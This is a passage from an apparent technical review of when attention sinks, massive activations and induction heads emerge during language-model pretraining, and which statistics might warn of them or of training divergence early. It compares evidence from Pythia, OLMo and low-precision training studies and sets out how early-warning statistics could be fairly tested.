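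The recovery depends partly on an attention head that lowers the score of the repeated name. This head was identified at the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M by replacing each head's output in turn with an average and choosing the head whose replacement did the most damage. The same head was then measured at earlier checkpoints.

| Step | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's score |
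|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.22 |

At step 3,000, the head's attention has reached 91% of its final value, but its effect on the score has reached only 22%. The attention could therefore give early warning, but at step 3,000 nobody would have known which of the model's 144 heads to watch. Other heads may have made similar jumps without later affecting the score, and the study did not count them. Knowing this head's index would not help with the next model, since the suppressing head differed even between two GPT-2 training runs.

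None of this is a flaw in the study, which was designed to trace how a known mechanism developed. Copying the mature head's weights into the step-2,000 model closed 35% of the gap to the model's final performance, so the head clearly matters. Testing prediction would require applying one rule to all 144 heads at every checkpoint and counting how many of the flagged heads later suppressed the repeated name.

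The three largest channels in Pythia-410M are in place by about step 4,000, but you need the final checkpoint to know that they are the ones to track. McClendon and colleagues looked for a measurement that distinguishes large channels that survive from those that later collapse. Their main candidate was the "maintaining force", which compares the optimiser's push on a channel's weights with the pull of weight decay. It separated large channels from random ones, but its values overlapped for channels that survived and those that collapsed. One surviving channel had a negative force on held-out text.

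Taking the largest value over all heads or channels at each checkpoint avoids this hindsight, because the rule doesn't depend on which one wins.

### The candidates compared

A single arXiv search found no published direct comparison of these statistics as early signals in training. It could easily have missed one, and there was no separate search for the query-key angle or the value norm. The table gives the published evidence for each candidate. Values given relative to other tokens or channels are ratios.

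| Statistic | What it measures | Cost | Value before training | Evidence of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sink score | Average attention to the first token | Forward pass that keeps attention weights | 0.074 over 64 tokens | None found |
| Query-key angle | How closely queries point towards the first token's key | Forward pass | About 90° | None found |
| First-token norm | Length of its vector, relative to other tokens | Forward pass | About 1 | None found; up by step 1,000 in two Pythia models, as are sinks |
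| Value norm | Length of its value vector, relative to other tokens | Forward pass | About 1 | None found; shrinks steadily in OLMo-7B |
| Max-to-median ratio | Largest activation against a typical one | Forward pass | 5.0 for one token with 1,024 channels | None found |
| Kurtosis | How far a few values dominate | Forward pass | About 3 for one token | About 12 billion tokens before the loss diverged in one 8-bit run |
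| Normalisation gains | Learned scale of each channel | Reading the weights | 1 | None found |
| Norms of writing weights | Size of the weights that write to a channel | Reading the weights | Largest is 1.04 times the median | None found for onset |
| Gradient at the first token | Gradient reaching its value vector, relative to the next 31 tokens | Forward and backward pass | 1.6 to 4.3 | None found |

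The two statistics that need only the weights take the least compute, and they vary little at initialization. In a model the size of Pythia-410M, each of the 1,024 MLP output channels has 4,096 incoming weights. If the initial weights are independent normal draws, the lengths of these weight vectors vary by only about 1.1%, and the longest is typically 1.04 times the median. A ratio of 1.2 would therefore stand out, whereas the max-to-median ratio of the activations starts at 5 and varies between tokens. The weight statistics can give false alarms, however, because training changes many weights that never produce a massive activation.

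Normalisation gains look less promising. In McClendon and colleagues' small model, the gain on the massive channel fell from 1.0 to 0.69 over training. But the eight largest channels all had gains between about 0.65 and 0.84, compared with a median of about 1.25, so a low gain doesn't distinguish the massive channel from other large ones. The gain could also be falling in response to the activation's growth, in which case it would give no warning.

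The gradient statistic starts above 1 because, even with evenly spread attention, the first token collects gradient from more positions than later tokens do. In a 2,048-token sequence, its value gradient would be about 1.6 times the average for the next 31 tokens if all the incoming gradients pointed the same way, and about 4.3 times if they were unrelated. A ratio of 3 early in training may therefore not be a warning sign. The ratios of 10 to 100 that Chen and colleagues found in trained models are well above this baseline.

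Where the gradient is measured also matters. When McClendon and colleagues removed large channels one at a time, the product of the residual-stream gradient's size and the token's root-mean-square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. A growing norm therefore hides a growing gradient in the residual stream, so the gradient should be measured at the normalised input to the attention block or at the value vectors.

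*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* suggests another candidate, with a threshold that seems to follow from theory. The paper measures how strongly tokens' attention outputs vary together and compares the resulting eigenvalues with those of random noise. With pure noise in 512 tokens and 2,048 channels, eigenvalues should not exceed about 2.25 times the average, so a larger one would indicate structure, such as a sink.

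This threshold would probably trigger a warning at step 0, because the outputs are far from uniform noise even before training begins. When attention is spread evenly, the first token's output is a single value vector, while the 512th token's output is the average of 512 of them, which is about 23 times shorter if the vectors are unrelated. The theory also implies that a weak pattern produces no separate eigenvalue until its strength passes a minimum, so measuring attention directly could detect a sink sooner. Neither problem matters much in the paper itself, which applies the comparison to a trained model to study gating.

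### Where in the network to look

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces the massive activations in each of ten finished models to a single layer, which it calls the Massive Emergence Layer.

| Model | Emergence layer |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B-chat | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | 7 |

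The paper examines Qwen3-4B most closely. At layer 7, the normalisation before the MLP gives the first token a much larger output than the others, and the MLP then amplifies the difference. The emergence layer was the same for questions, mathematics, logic and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens. Removing the normalisation reduced the massive activation but did not eliminate it.

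More surprisingly, the large activation still appeared in intermediate layers after the MLP was removed, then faded with depth. Other layers can evidently produce large values at the first token, so the single-layer description may be too simple. The several stages in Pythia 410M and the one or two step-up blocks that Sun and colleagues traced also suggest that more than one layer can be involved.

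An average over the whole network can hide a change that begins in one layer. Suppose a study of a 24-layer model measures the size of each MLP's output at the first token relative to other tokens. The ratio is 1 in every layer before training, and then changes only in layer 5.

| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| Each of the other 23 layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
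| Average over 24 layers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.1 |

If the alarm threshold is twice the untrained value, layer 5 crosses it at checkpoint B, but the average doesn't cross it until checkpoint D, when layer 5 has already reached 30.

Averaging across layers dilutes a large value much less in the residual stream, where the value persists through many layers. If layers 5 to 22 all had the values shown for layer 5, the average at checkpoint B would be 2.5, enough to trigger the alarm. Measuring each layer separately therefore matters most for the weights and outputs of individual blocks. It still helps for the residual stream, because an average could hide the opposite trends that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found at different depths.

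Taking the largest value over all layers increases false alarms. If each layer has a 1% chance of a false alarm at a checkpoint, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one of 24 layers gives a false alarm is 21%. Over ten independent checkpoints, it is 91%. Layers in a real model share a residual stream, so the true figures would be lower. The threshold should still be based on how the 24-layer maximum varies in runs without the phenomenon.

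Monitoring for massive activations could start with the first eight layers, which include every emergence layer in the table and the stages in Pythia 410M. The last few layers should have a separate alarm, because *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds massive activations forming again in the model's last two layers. The early-layer pattern comes from finished models, though, and McClendon and colleagues found that the onset layer can vary with the seed.

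*Before Attention Sinks Form* describes a signal that appears in earlier layers of a finished model, not earlier in training. In a single forward pass, token representations change two to three layers before the sink forms. The paper defines the sink's formation as the first layer where at least half the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. It then tests whether the singular values of the hidden states help predict how many layers remain before that layer.

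The test compares prompts only within the same model and at the same layer. Otherwise, a predictor could do well by learning the layer where sinks usually form. Attention alone predicted sinks forming in the next layer with an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding the singular values raised it to 0.913. In the strictest comparison, the singular values improved predictions for the next two layers by 0.107 and for the next three by 0.053, but not for the next four.

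The effect was less certain on 372 previously unexamined Qwen3 prompts. The estimated gain in predicting a sink exactly two layers ahead was positive, but its confidence interval included zero. The paper doesn't claim to have found a universal warning statistic.

In Qwen3, ten prompts formed sinks at layer 3 and forty at layer 7, but massive activations appeared abruptly at layer 6 in both groups. The ten early sinks therefore formed three layers before the massive activations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that sinks follow from massive activations. Monitoring only massive activations would have missed those early sinks.

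### Evidence from low-precision training

In the clearest report of a lead time, the warning came before a training run diverged, meaning that its loss shot up and training broke down. Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, trained models with 8-bit arithmetic for every matrix multiplication inside the transformer blocks, including those in attention. They tracked the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values throughout training.

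In one run that later failed, kurtosis departed from its usual slow growth at about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm, a standard warning sign, did not spike consistently until 12 billion, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion. A team monitoring kurtosis could have had about 12 billion tokens of warning, compared with 3 billion from the gradient norm.

This is encouraging but falls short of a test. The comparison is between one failed run and one successful run, and the authors call the kurtosis only a potential early sign. They did not fix an alarm threshold in advance or count how often kurtosis leaves its trend in runs that turn out well. The same paper reports when the loss diverged in five other model and size combinations:

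| Architecture | Parameters | Tokens at divergence (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 390 million | 0.7 |
| Llama3 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 |
| Llama3 | 8 billion | 6.6 |
| OLMo2 | 390 million | 3.3 |
| OLMo2 | 1.5 billion | 15.9 |

An alarm at 3 billion tokens would have come too late for the two smaller Llama3 models and barely in time for the smaller OLMo2 model. Kurtosis might have changed earlier in those runs, and plotting it for all five would be an easy next step. For comparison, one model with 1.5 billion parameters that used Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own architecture trained on 420 billion tokens without diverging.

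A run that shows few early signs of trouble can still fail later. Another design survived the main phase of training but diverged after the learning rate began to fall, at about 42 billion tokens. Outliers in the queries, keys and values were much larger in its later layers during that phase. Most of the paper's kurtosis curves are averaged over layers, which could delay the warning in a case like this.

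Tracking the normalisation gains, which requires only the weights and takes little compute, might also have given early warning here. The paper attributes an early divergence to the learned gains that scale queries and keys, which grew explosively in low precision. Freezing them made training much more stable. The paper does not report how much warning the gains would have given.

The printed formula is probably wrong, which matters to anyone repeating the measurement. It divides the mean fourth power by the variance of the squared values. This ratio is 1.5 for normally distributed data and falls towards 1 as outliers grow, which is the opposite of what the text describes. The description fits the usual version, which divides by the square of the mean squared value.

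*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* tracked kurtosis during 4-bit training. Activation kurtosis was volatile early on, with repeated spikes in the Qwen3 model that moved between channels from about step 400 to step 5,400. At the study's batch size of 4 million tokens, that is roughly 1.6 to 22 billion tokens, which covers much of the period when sinks and outlier dimensions form in Pythia. A simple threshold on activation kurtosis would therefore raise many false alarms in that period. Weight kurtosis rose more smoothly and then levelled off, so it may be a better warning signal.

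The 4-bit study also found that the maximum attention score before the softmax grew from 4 to 10 during training while attention became more concentrated. A sink needs a large gap between scores, so the maximum could be a useful early signal, though it doesn't show whether the first token receives the attention.

The study used its measurements to decide which channels to protect. With the full method, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss was 0.58% higher than with 16-bit training, compared with 0.94% higher for standard 4-bit training. This result supports tracking outliers during a run, but it isn't evidence that kurtosis can forecast divergence. The study describes its conclusions as largely based on correlations.

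### A fair test

A fair comparison would require setting every threshold on one group of runs and applying it unchanged to another. PolyPythias has ten seeds at each size, so this needs no new training. A researcher could set the thresholds on five seeds each of the 70M and 160M models, then test them on the other five, and then on the 410M model and OLMo-2. A threshold that works only on new seeds of the same model may just reflect that model's scale.

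These runs can't show how often an alarm is false, however, because sinks form in every Pythia model that researchers have tested. An alarm that went off at step 256 in every run would look perfect. The test also needs runs in which sinks never form, such as the gated models, models with unnormalised sigmoid attention, or models trained on very little text. The last group is the most useful because it has the same architecture as a normal run. A statistic might distinguish a gated or sigmoid model by its design rather than by anything that leads to a sink.

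The number of negative runs limits how precisely the test can estimate the false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Thirty runs without a false alarm would lower that limit to about 10%. This is feasible for small models. At the speed He and colleagues reported for their 31-million-parameter models, thirty runs of 2 billion tokens each would take about 130 hours on a single GPU.

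Each candidate statistic should also have to outperform two simple predictors. The first is the step number, because sinks form near step 1,000 in most Pythia runs and are therefore easy to predict without looking inside the model. The same-layer comparison in *Before Attention Sinks Form* suggests controlling for this by comparing runs at the same training step and testing whether the statistic identifies those that will form a sink sooner. The second predictor is the current average attention to the first token. A norm, gradient or kurtosis that doesn't improve predictions based on that average might still help explain why sinks form, but it would be of little use for early warning.

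## Whether onset coincides with other changes in training

During the first few billion tokens of training, a language model's loss falls steeply, it starts to copy repeated phrases, its learning rate climbs to a peak, and the geometry of its token representations shifts. In Pythia, attention sinks and massive activations also appear during this period. The timing could be a clue to their cause, but public checkpoints are so far apart that unrelated changes can look simultaneous.

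### Loss and word-pair statistics

An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens its loss is close to the natural logarithm of 50,000, or 10.8. The loss first falls steeply because the model learns which tokens are common. The model then learns bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which.

In Macocco and colleagues' results, Pythia-12B still predicted a few common words too often at step 500, and its accuracy then rose from 11% to 26% by step 2,000. The move to bigrams therefore seems to fall between those steps, although accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from word pairs. Comparing the model's predictions at each checkpoint with the word-pair frequencies in Pythia's training data would give a better date.

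Sinks appear in about the same range, but falling loss explains them poorly. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, runs with almost equal loss could end with very different sink rates.

### Induction heads

If "A B" appears in a text and A comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked the appearance of these heads to a bump in the loss curve and a sudden improvement in how well models use context.

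A common test for induction heads gives the model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head with uniform attention scores about 0.014, so even a moderate induction head is easy to detect.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with many batch sizes and context lengths. They fitted straight-line segments to each model's score curve and took the first bend as the onset. Model size made no significant difference, and the onset step followed a simple formula:

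onset step = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size makes the onset occur about 23% earlier in steps, but after the model has trained on about 55% more text. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, and onset times varied little across three random seeds.

For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, at every model size. This prediction is not fully independent, because Aoyama and colleagues say the formula covers a range of models that includes Pythia models.

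Direct measurements give a slightly later date. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models and found that induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 in all of them. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* narrows this down for Pythia 1B. It counts a head as an induction head once its selectivity, defined as its attention to the correct token divided by a uniform baseline, reaches 50. The head that is strongest in the finished model had a selectivity of 0.2 at step 256 and 3.9 at step 512. By step 1,000, the strongest head at that point had reached 125.

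The paper describes the period between steps 512 and 3,000 as unresolved because its main set has no checkpoints between them. The value for step 1,000 comes from a separate check of the noise level. One of the paper's tables shows a head passing the threshold by 0.5 billion tokens, which conflicts with its other results. In those other results, an induction head first passes the threshold between steps 512 and 1,000. This is consistent with step 390 because the formula predicts when the curve starts to bend, not when it reaches a high threshold.

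### Sinks and induction heads in the same checkpoints

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also dates the appearance of sinks, in the same checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. A head counts as a sink if its selectivity for the first token is at least 30 and higher than for any other pattern tested. In the paper's sequences of 256 random tokens, 30 times uniform attention from the last token is a weight of about 0.12. The usual threshold is higher, at 0.3, but it applies to an average over all tokens instead of a single position.

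The paper concludes that sinks take 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to appear as induction heads in OLMo and OLMoE. However, it dates induction heads from the appearance of the third one and sinks from the point when half of all heads have become sinks, which is a much stricter standard. The table below uses the third head of each kind. The ranges, in billions of tokens, run from the last checkpoint before the change to the first one after it.

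| Model | Three induction heads | Three sink heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1–6.3 | 1.1–6.3 | 80–300 |
| OLMo 1B | 10–23 | 52–117 | 117–264 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | By 20 | By 20 | 104–419 |

When both kinds of head are judged by the same standard, only OLMo 1B shows a clear order, with sinks appearing later by a factor of 2 to 12. OLMoE already had both kinds at its first public checkpoint, including about nine sink heads. In Pythia 1B, both kinds first appeared between the same two checkpoints.

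The dates for OLMo 1B are less certain than the table suggests. The paper's text mentions a first sink at 10 billion tokens, but its tables show none up to 52 billion. The paper also counts sinks only at the first token, but at least one larger OLMo model has a second sink at the first delimiter.

### The end of warmup

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw sinks in two Pythia models by around step 1,000, before the learning rate peaked at step 1,430. The learning rate was then about 70% of its peak. It may still affect when sinks appear, since a higher learning rate means larger updates and Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerged later with smaller learning rates.

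Gu and colleagues' small model had a warmup of only 100 steps, and its sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, at least 900 steps after warmup ended. Sinks formed before the end of warmup in one case and long after it in the other, so reaching the peak learning rate cannot be what triggers them.

Onset could still depend on the total amount of learning, measured as the sum of the learning rate over all steps. If the rate rises linearly during Pythia's warmup, the total by step n equals n²/2,860 steps at the peak rate. By step 1,000, Pythia had completed the equivalent of 350 full-rate steps, compared with 950 for the small model. Pythia's sinks therefore appeared after less than 40% as much full-rate training. Total learning rate alone doesn't seem to determine when sinks appear, though the two cases also differ in peak rate, model size and batch size.

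### Phases of representation geometry

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked how many directions representations use in Pythia and OLMo-2. They took the last token's vector from each of many texts, subtracted the average vector, and calculated the effective rank, which is the exponential of the matrix entropy.

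The effective rank is 100 if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions. In both suites, effective rank first collapsed, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The collapse coincided with the rise in the learning rate, when models produced repetitive text. As effective rank grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely. During the final fall, the models improved at answering factual questions that depend on longer context.

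The collapse therefore occurs before about step 1,430 in Pythia and step 2,000 in OLMo-2 7B. But each suite uses only one warmup length, so public checkpoints cannot be used to test whether a longer warmup would prolong the collapse.

Song and colleagues give a more precise date for Pythia-1.4B. They examined 19 checkpoints and calculated two quantities for each document at each layer. The document dimension is another measure of how many directions the tokens vary along:

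d_C = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Document distinguishability compares two quantities, the distance between a document's average vector and the average of other documents, and the variation among the document's own tokens. Plotting one against the other at each layer gives a path through the layers. In eight fully trained models from families other than Pythia, the later layers all fell in the same small region, which the authors call the working phase. In Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the later-layer states were in this region at step 256, but the vast majority were by step 512.

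Like the sink rate, a share of this kind can make a steady change look sudden, but a second measurement supports an abrupt change. A fitted coefficient for how much each layer continues the previous layer's movement also dropped to near zero between the same two checkpoints. The coefficient is also useful at step 0, when the untrained model's states happen to lie in the working region, because it matches the coefficients of other untrained networks.

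### Retrieval heads in OLMo-2

Retrieval heads find a specific fact in a long text and help the model copy it. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random passphrase in a long passage and asked the model to repeat it. A head counted as a retrieval head if its highest attention weight fell on the passphrase in more than 10% of cases. Disabling the 87 heads that met this threshold in the finished OLMo-2 7B reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

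The study applied the test to 45 checkpoints between 84 and 3,859 billion tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens (step 480,000), then rose to between 300 and 449. The finished model's count is only 87, so either the measurement settings or the last stage of training must strongly affect the count, which makes the timing of the rise more useful than its size.

### One timeline

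The table gives the last checkpoint before each change and the first one after it, so the change happened between the two. A single number is a scheduled event, a prediction or an approximate date. The sink dates are in bold. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also dated function-vector heads, which develop later and carry a compact description of the task shown in a prompt.

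| Change | Model | Steps | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers enter the working phase | Pythia-1.4B | 256–512 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Induction scores begin to rise (formula) | Pythia, all sizes | 390 | 0.8 |
| An induction head reaches a selectivity of 50 | Pythia 1B | 512–1,000 | 1.1–2.1 |
| **Sinks are visible** | Pythia 410M and 6.9B | 1–1,000 | 0–2.1 |
| **Three sink heads** | Pythia 1B | 512–3,000 | 1.1–6.3 |
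| Accuracy rises from 11% to 26% | Pythia-12B | 500–2,000 | 1.0–4.2 |
| Warmup ends | Pythia, all sizes | 1,430 | 3.0 |
| Outlier dimensions pass half their final count | Pythia-12B | 2,000–3,000 | 4.2–6.3 |
| Function-vector heads emerge | Seven Pythia models | 16,000 | 34 |
| Warmup ends | Gu and colleagues' small model | 100 | 0.1 |
| **Sinks appear** | Gu and colleagues' small model | 1,000–2,000 | 1–2 |
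| Three induction heads | OLMo 1B | 5,000–11,000 | 10–23 |
| **Three sink heads** | OLMo 1B | 25,000–56,000 | 52–117 |
| Warmup ends | OLMo-2 7B | 2,000 | 8.4 |
| Retrieval heads multiply | OLMo-2 7B | 480,000 | 2,014 |

If Pythia models of different sizes develop at the same pace, the two sink rows together place the onset of sinks between steps 512 and 1,000. An induction head crosses its threshold in the same interval. The geometry jump occurs in the previous interval, so it probably precedes fully formed sinks, although weaker attention to the first token could already be growing by then. Function-vector heads and retrieval heads appear too late to be part of the same event.

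Attention sinks and induction heads could first appear between the same two checkpoints because they have a common cause, because one makes the other possible, because one affects how researchers measure the other, or by chance.

### Chance in a crowded window

Pythia has few checkpoints in the period when most of these changes occur. If an unrelated change is equally likely to fall anywhere between steps 64 and 4,000 on a logarithmic scale, it has a 16% chance of landing between steps 512 and 1,000. With five unrelated changes, the chance that at least one lands there is 59%. A single match with the sink onset is therefore weak evidence of a connection.

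Repeating the match across Pythia's sizes adds less evidence than it seems to, because Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same induction date for every size. If sinks also form at a similar step in every size, the same coincidence will recur each time. A match across suites with different batch sizes and data would be much more convincing. OLMo 1B doesn't show this match, since its sinks appeared well after its induction heads.

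### When one change distorts the measurement of another

A sink token can make the geometry of a whole document appear to change. For example, a document of 2,048 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and vary equally along 100 directions has a document dimension of 100. If the first token's vector grows to length 100 in a new direction, the variance in that direction becomes 100²/2,048, or about 4.9, while the variance in all the other directions totals 1. The document dimension falls to about 1.5, although the other 2,047 tokens have not changed.

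In this example, distinguishability would also fall, by a factor of about 49. The sink's contribution is nearly the same in every document, so it cancels when comparing document averages, but it still increases the variation within each document. The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describes a similar effect on matrix entropy.

Song and colleagues avoid the problem by removing the first 16 positions, the last position and any other token whose norm is more than eight times the median. This filter seems strict enough, since one remaining token just below the cut-off would only lower the dimension in the example from 100 to 97. After filtering, the document dimension in Pythia-1.4B still drops sharply early on, recovers, and falls again late in training. The jump between steps 256 and 512 also comes from filtered data, so sink tokens can't be directly responsible for either result.

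An indirect effect is still possible. A head that directs most of its attention to the sink adds little to ordinary tokens, which could change their geometry even after the sink token is removed.

Li and colleagues avoid direct contamination differently, by using only the last token of each text. Their results resemble those of Song and colleagues, which is good evidence that the rise and fall in dimension is real. Outlier dimensions could still affect both studies because they are present at ordinary tokens. Subtracting the average vector removes the constant part of an outlier dimension but not its variation. In a model with 2,048 equally variable channels, giving one channel ten times the standard deviation of the others lowers the dimension from 2,048 to 383. If an outlier dimension's values follow word frequency, as Puccetti and colleagues found in BERT, some of the late fall in dimension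 could reflect that variation.

The directions with the most variance may also matter little to the model's abilities. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten from Pythia-6.9B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 0.896 to 0.893. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 0.202.

Sinks can also hide induction heads. A head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that gives 0.7 to the first token cannot have a prefix-matching score above 0.3. The test in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* can instead miss sinks, because it measures attention at a repeated token, where an induction head has something to copy. It would count a head that attends mostly to the first token everywhere else as an induction head. Measuring sinks on text without repetition, and induction on repeated text, would reduce both problems.

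The sudden rise in retrieval heads could have a similar explanation. A head that gives 0.31 of its attention to the first token and 0.29 to the passphrase has its highest weight on the first token. If those weights become 0.29 and 0.31, it counts as a retrieval head, although its attention has barely changed. A slight weakening of sinks across many heads could therefore make the count jump sharply, unless the method excludes the first token. Plotting the total attention on the passphrase, which Bayram also recorded, would show whether the change was gradual.

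### Evidence for a shared cause

The number and size of weight updates are the most plausible shared cause. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the onset of induction heads in updates, adjusted for how much text each update uses. Sinks also depend strongly on the learning rate, and some evidence from Gu and colleagues' batch-size runs suggests that their onset depends more closely on the number of updates than on the number of tokens.

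The two changes could share a cause without happening at the same step. For batches of about a million tokens, as in Gu and colleagues' small model, the formula predicts that induction starts between steps 420 and 600 for any sequence length from 1,024 to 4,096. That would be at least 400 steps before the sinks appeared. The formula comes from models with a different design and learning rate, so measuring induction in Gu and colleagues' checkpoints would be a better test.

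The difference between Pythia and OLMo 1B is harder to explain if a single process sets the timing of both sinks and induction heads. Both models use about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the formula places induction at a similar point in each, at less than a billion tokens. Sinks were visible in Pythia by 2.1 billion tokens, but OLMo 1B had fewer than three sink heads at 52 billion. A shared process should have delayed induction in OLMo 1B by a similar factor. Its third induction head did appear late, between 10 and 23 billion tokens, but the paper's recall figures suggest that one of its final induction heads was already present at 2 billion, the first checkpoint.

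*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* also reports a possible common precursor to induction heads and sinks. Before a head becomes either one, its outputs start to vary along more directions. In the strongest induction head of Pythia 1B, the effective number of directions rose from 2.6 to 27 between steps 64 and 256. But this number is also high for heads in the first two layers, and those heads never become sinks in any of the three models, so it probably shows only that a head has begun to do something specific, not what it is doing.

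### Whether one enables the other

OLMo 1B is the best evidence that induction heads do not need sinks. It had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens but no sink heads at 52 billion, at least by the paper's criterion.

Sinks do not seem to need induction heads either. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a transformer normally needs at least two attention layers to form an induction head. The small character model in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* has only one layer, yet its head attends to the start token when it has nothing to copy. That model does learn a simpler kind of copying, so sinks may still need some task that a head performs only part of the time.

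Gao and Gao (2026) show in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* how copying could make sinks useful. They gave models short sentences with made-up labels, such as "foo" for a pleasant evening and "bar" for a bad meal, and asked for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, certain heads copy the matching label if some label has already appeared more than once. Otherwise, they attend mainly to the first token and copy no particular label. In one head, switching on the internal signal that marks a repeated label reduced attention to the first token from 0.91 to 0.37.

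Across OLMo-2's checkpoints, Gao and Gao found that the model first learned to copy a repeated label, then to put attention on the first token as a sink, and finally to choose labels by the meaning of the sentence. They argue that suppressing copying is useful only once the model can copy. This order supports the idea that copying creates a need for a sink. However, the result shows only when particular heads begin to use the sink on one task, and other heads might already have sinks by then.

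*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found that only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Some of the heads that lost their induction role became sinks, and removing these no longer affected copying. Heads that became sinks remained sinks at every later checkpoint. This suggests that part of the long rise in sinks comes from heads that have lost an earlier role, but it cannot explain the first sinks in Pythia, which appear at about the same time as the first induction heads.

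### Why two curves from one run prove little

Bayram found that as the number of retrieval heads in OLMo-2 7B grew, the average size of the weights that produce queries fell (correlation −0.75 over 45 checkpoints). Bayram makes no claim about which change came first, because there is only one training run and each checkpoint closely resembles the one before it.

That caution is justified, because two smooth curves can correlate strongly even when neither affects the other. A straight line and a logarithm, measured at 45 evenly spaced points, have a correlation of 0.91. Sudden jumps can also correlate strongly when they happen at different times. If one quantity jumps after the 20th of 45 checkpoints and another after the 25th, their correlation is 0.80. At the average spacing in Bayram's study, those jumps would be about 430 billion tokens apart.

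The usual significance tests assume that checkpoints are independent. If each series has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring checkpoints, a standard correction reduces 45 points to the equivalent of about five independent ones. Correlating the changes between checkpoints instead of the values removes much of the shared trend, but if both series jump between the same two checkpoints, that can still dominate the result.

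In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested how well recent weight updates predict the next ones in Pythia-70M. Updates to the query, key and value weights became more consistent in direction as the loss reached its minimum at about step 50,000, and this consistency peaked near step 75,000. They are similarly cautious, saying that this timing isn't evidence that either change caused the other.

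In the same study, one kind of regularity in the query, key and value weights had largely faded by step 20,000. In Conjecture's survey of Pythia, these weights became heavy-tailed at about the same point in training. The two results could be connected, but the timing could also match by chance, since a researcher who compares enough curves will find some that change together.

### What seeds, closer checkpoints and interventions would add

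More closely spaced checkpoints are the most direct way to establish which change comes first. Dahiya's re-run of Pythia-160M has ten checkpoints after step 512, up to and including step 1,000, where the original has only the one at step 1,000. If induction scores rise 200 steps before or after attention to the first token does, the re-run should show it. But it covers only one seed, so the order could still be due to chance.

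More seeds could help test whether runs with stronger induction heads at step 1,000 also have stronger sinks. With ten seeds, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Even a significant correlation would not show whether one change enables the other or both share a cause, because some runs may simply be further along in every respect. Comparing onset dates across seeds would probably be less useful. Aoyama and colleagues' dates varied little between seeds, so all ten Pythia seeds at a given size might cross both thresholds between the same two checkpoints.

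Interventions can separate these explanations because they change one thing directly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a small model whose behaviour depends on 19 quantities. Three of them grew larger than the rest during training and together formed an induction head. With only those three free to change, the model still formed an induction head, slightly sooner than before. The other 16 had changed over the same period, but observing the original training run alone could not have established that those changes were unnecessary.

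A similar experiment for sinks could vary the batch size. With sequences of a fixed length, the formula predicts that going from 16 to 512 sequences per batch cuts the number of steps before induction appears by a factor of 3.6. If the number of steps before sinks appear fell by a much smaller factor, the timing of the two would probably not be linked. If it fell by the same factor, the two could still either share a cause or have one enable the other.

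Removing repetition from the training text could then distinguish those two. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training sequences that contained a repeated word pair. Among runs where induction heads formed, this share affected their strength but had no significant effect on when they started to form. At 30%, the lowest share reported, no induction heads formed. Training the same model on that text and measuring its sinks would test this with fairly little compute. If sinks appeared at the usual time, they would not depend on induction heads. If they didn't appear, the result would be harder to interpret, because less repetition may also make it less useful for heads to switch between copying and staying inactive.
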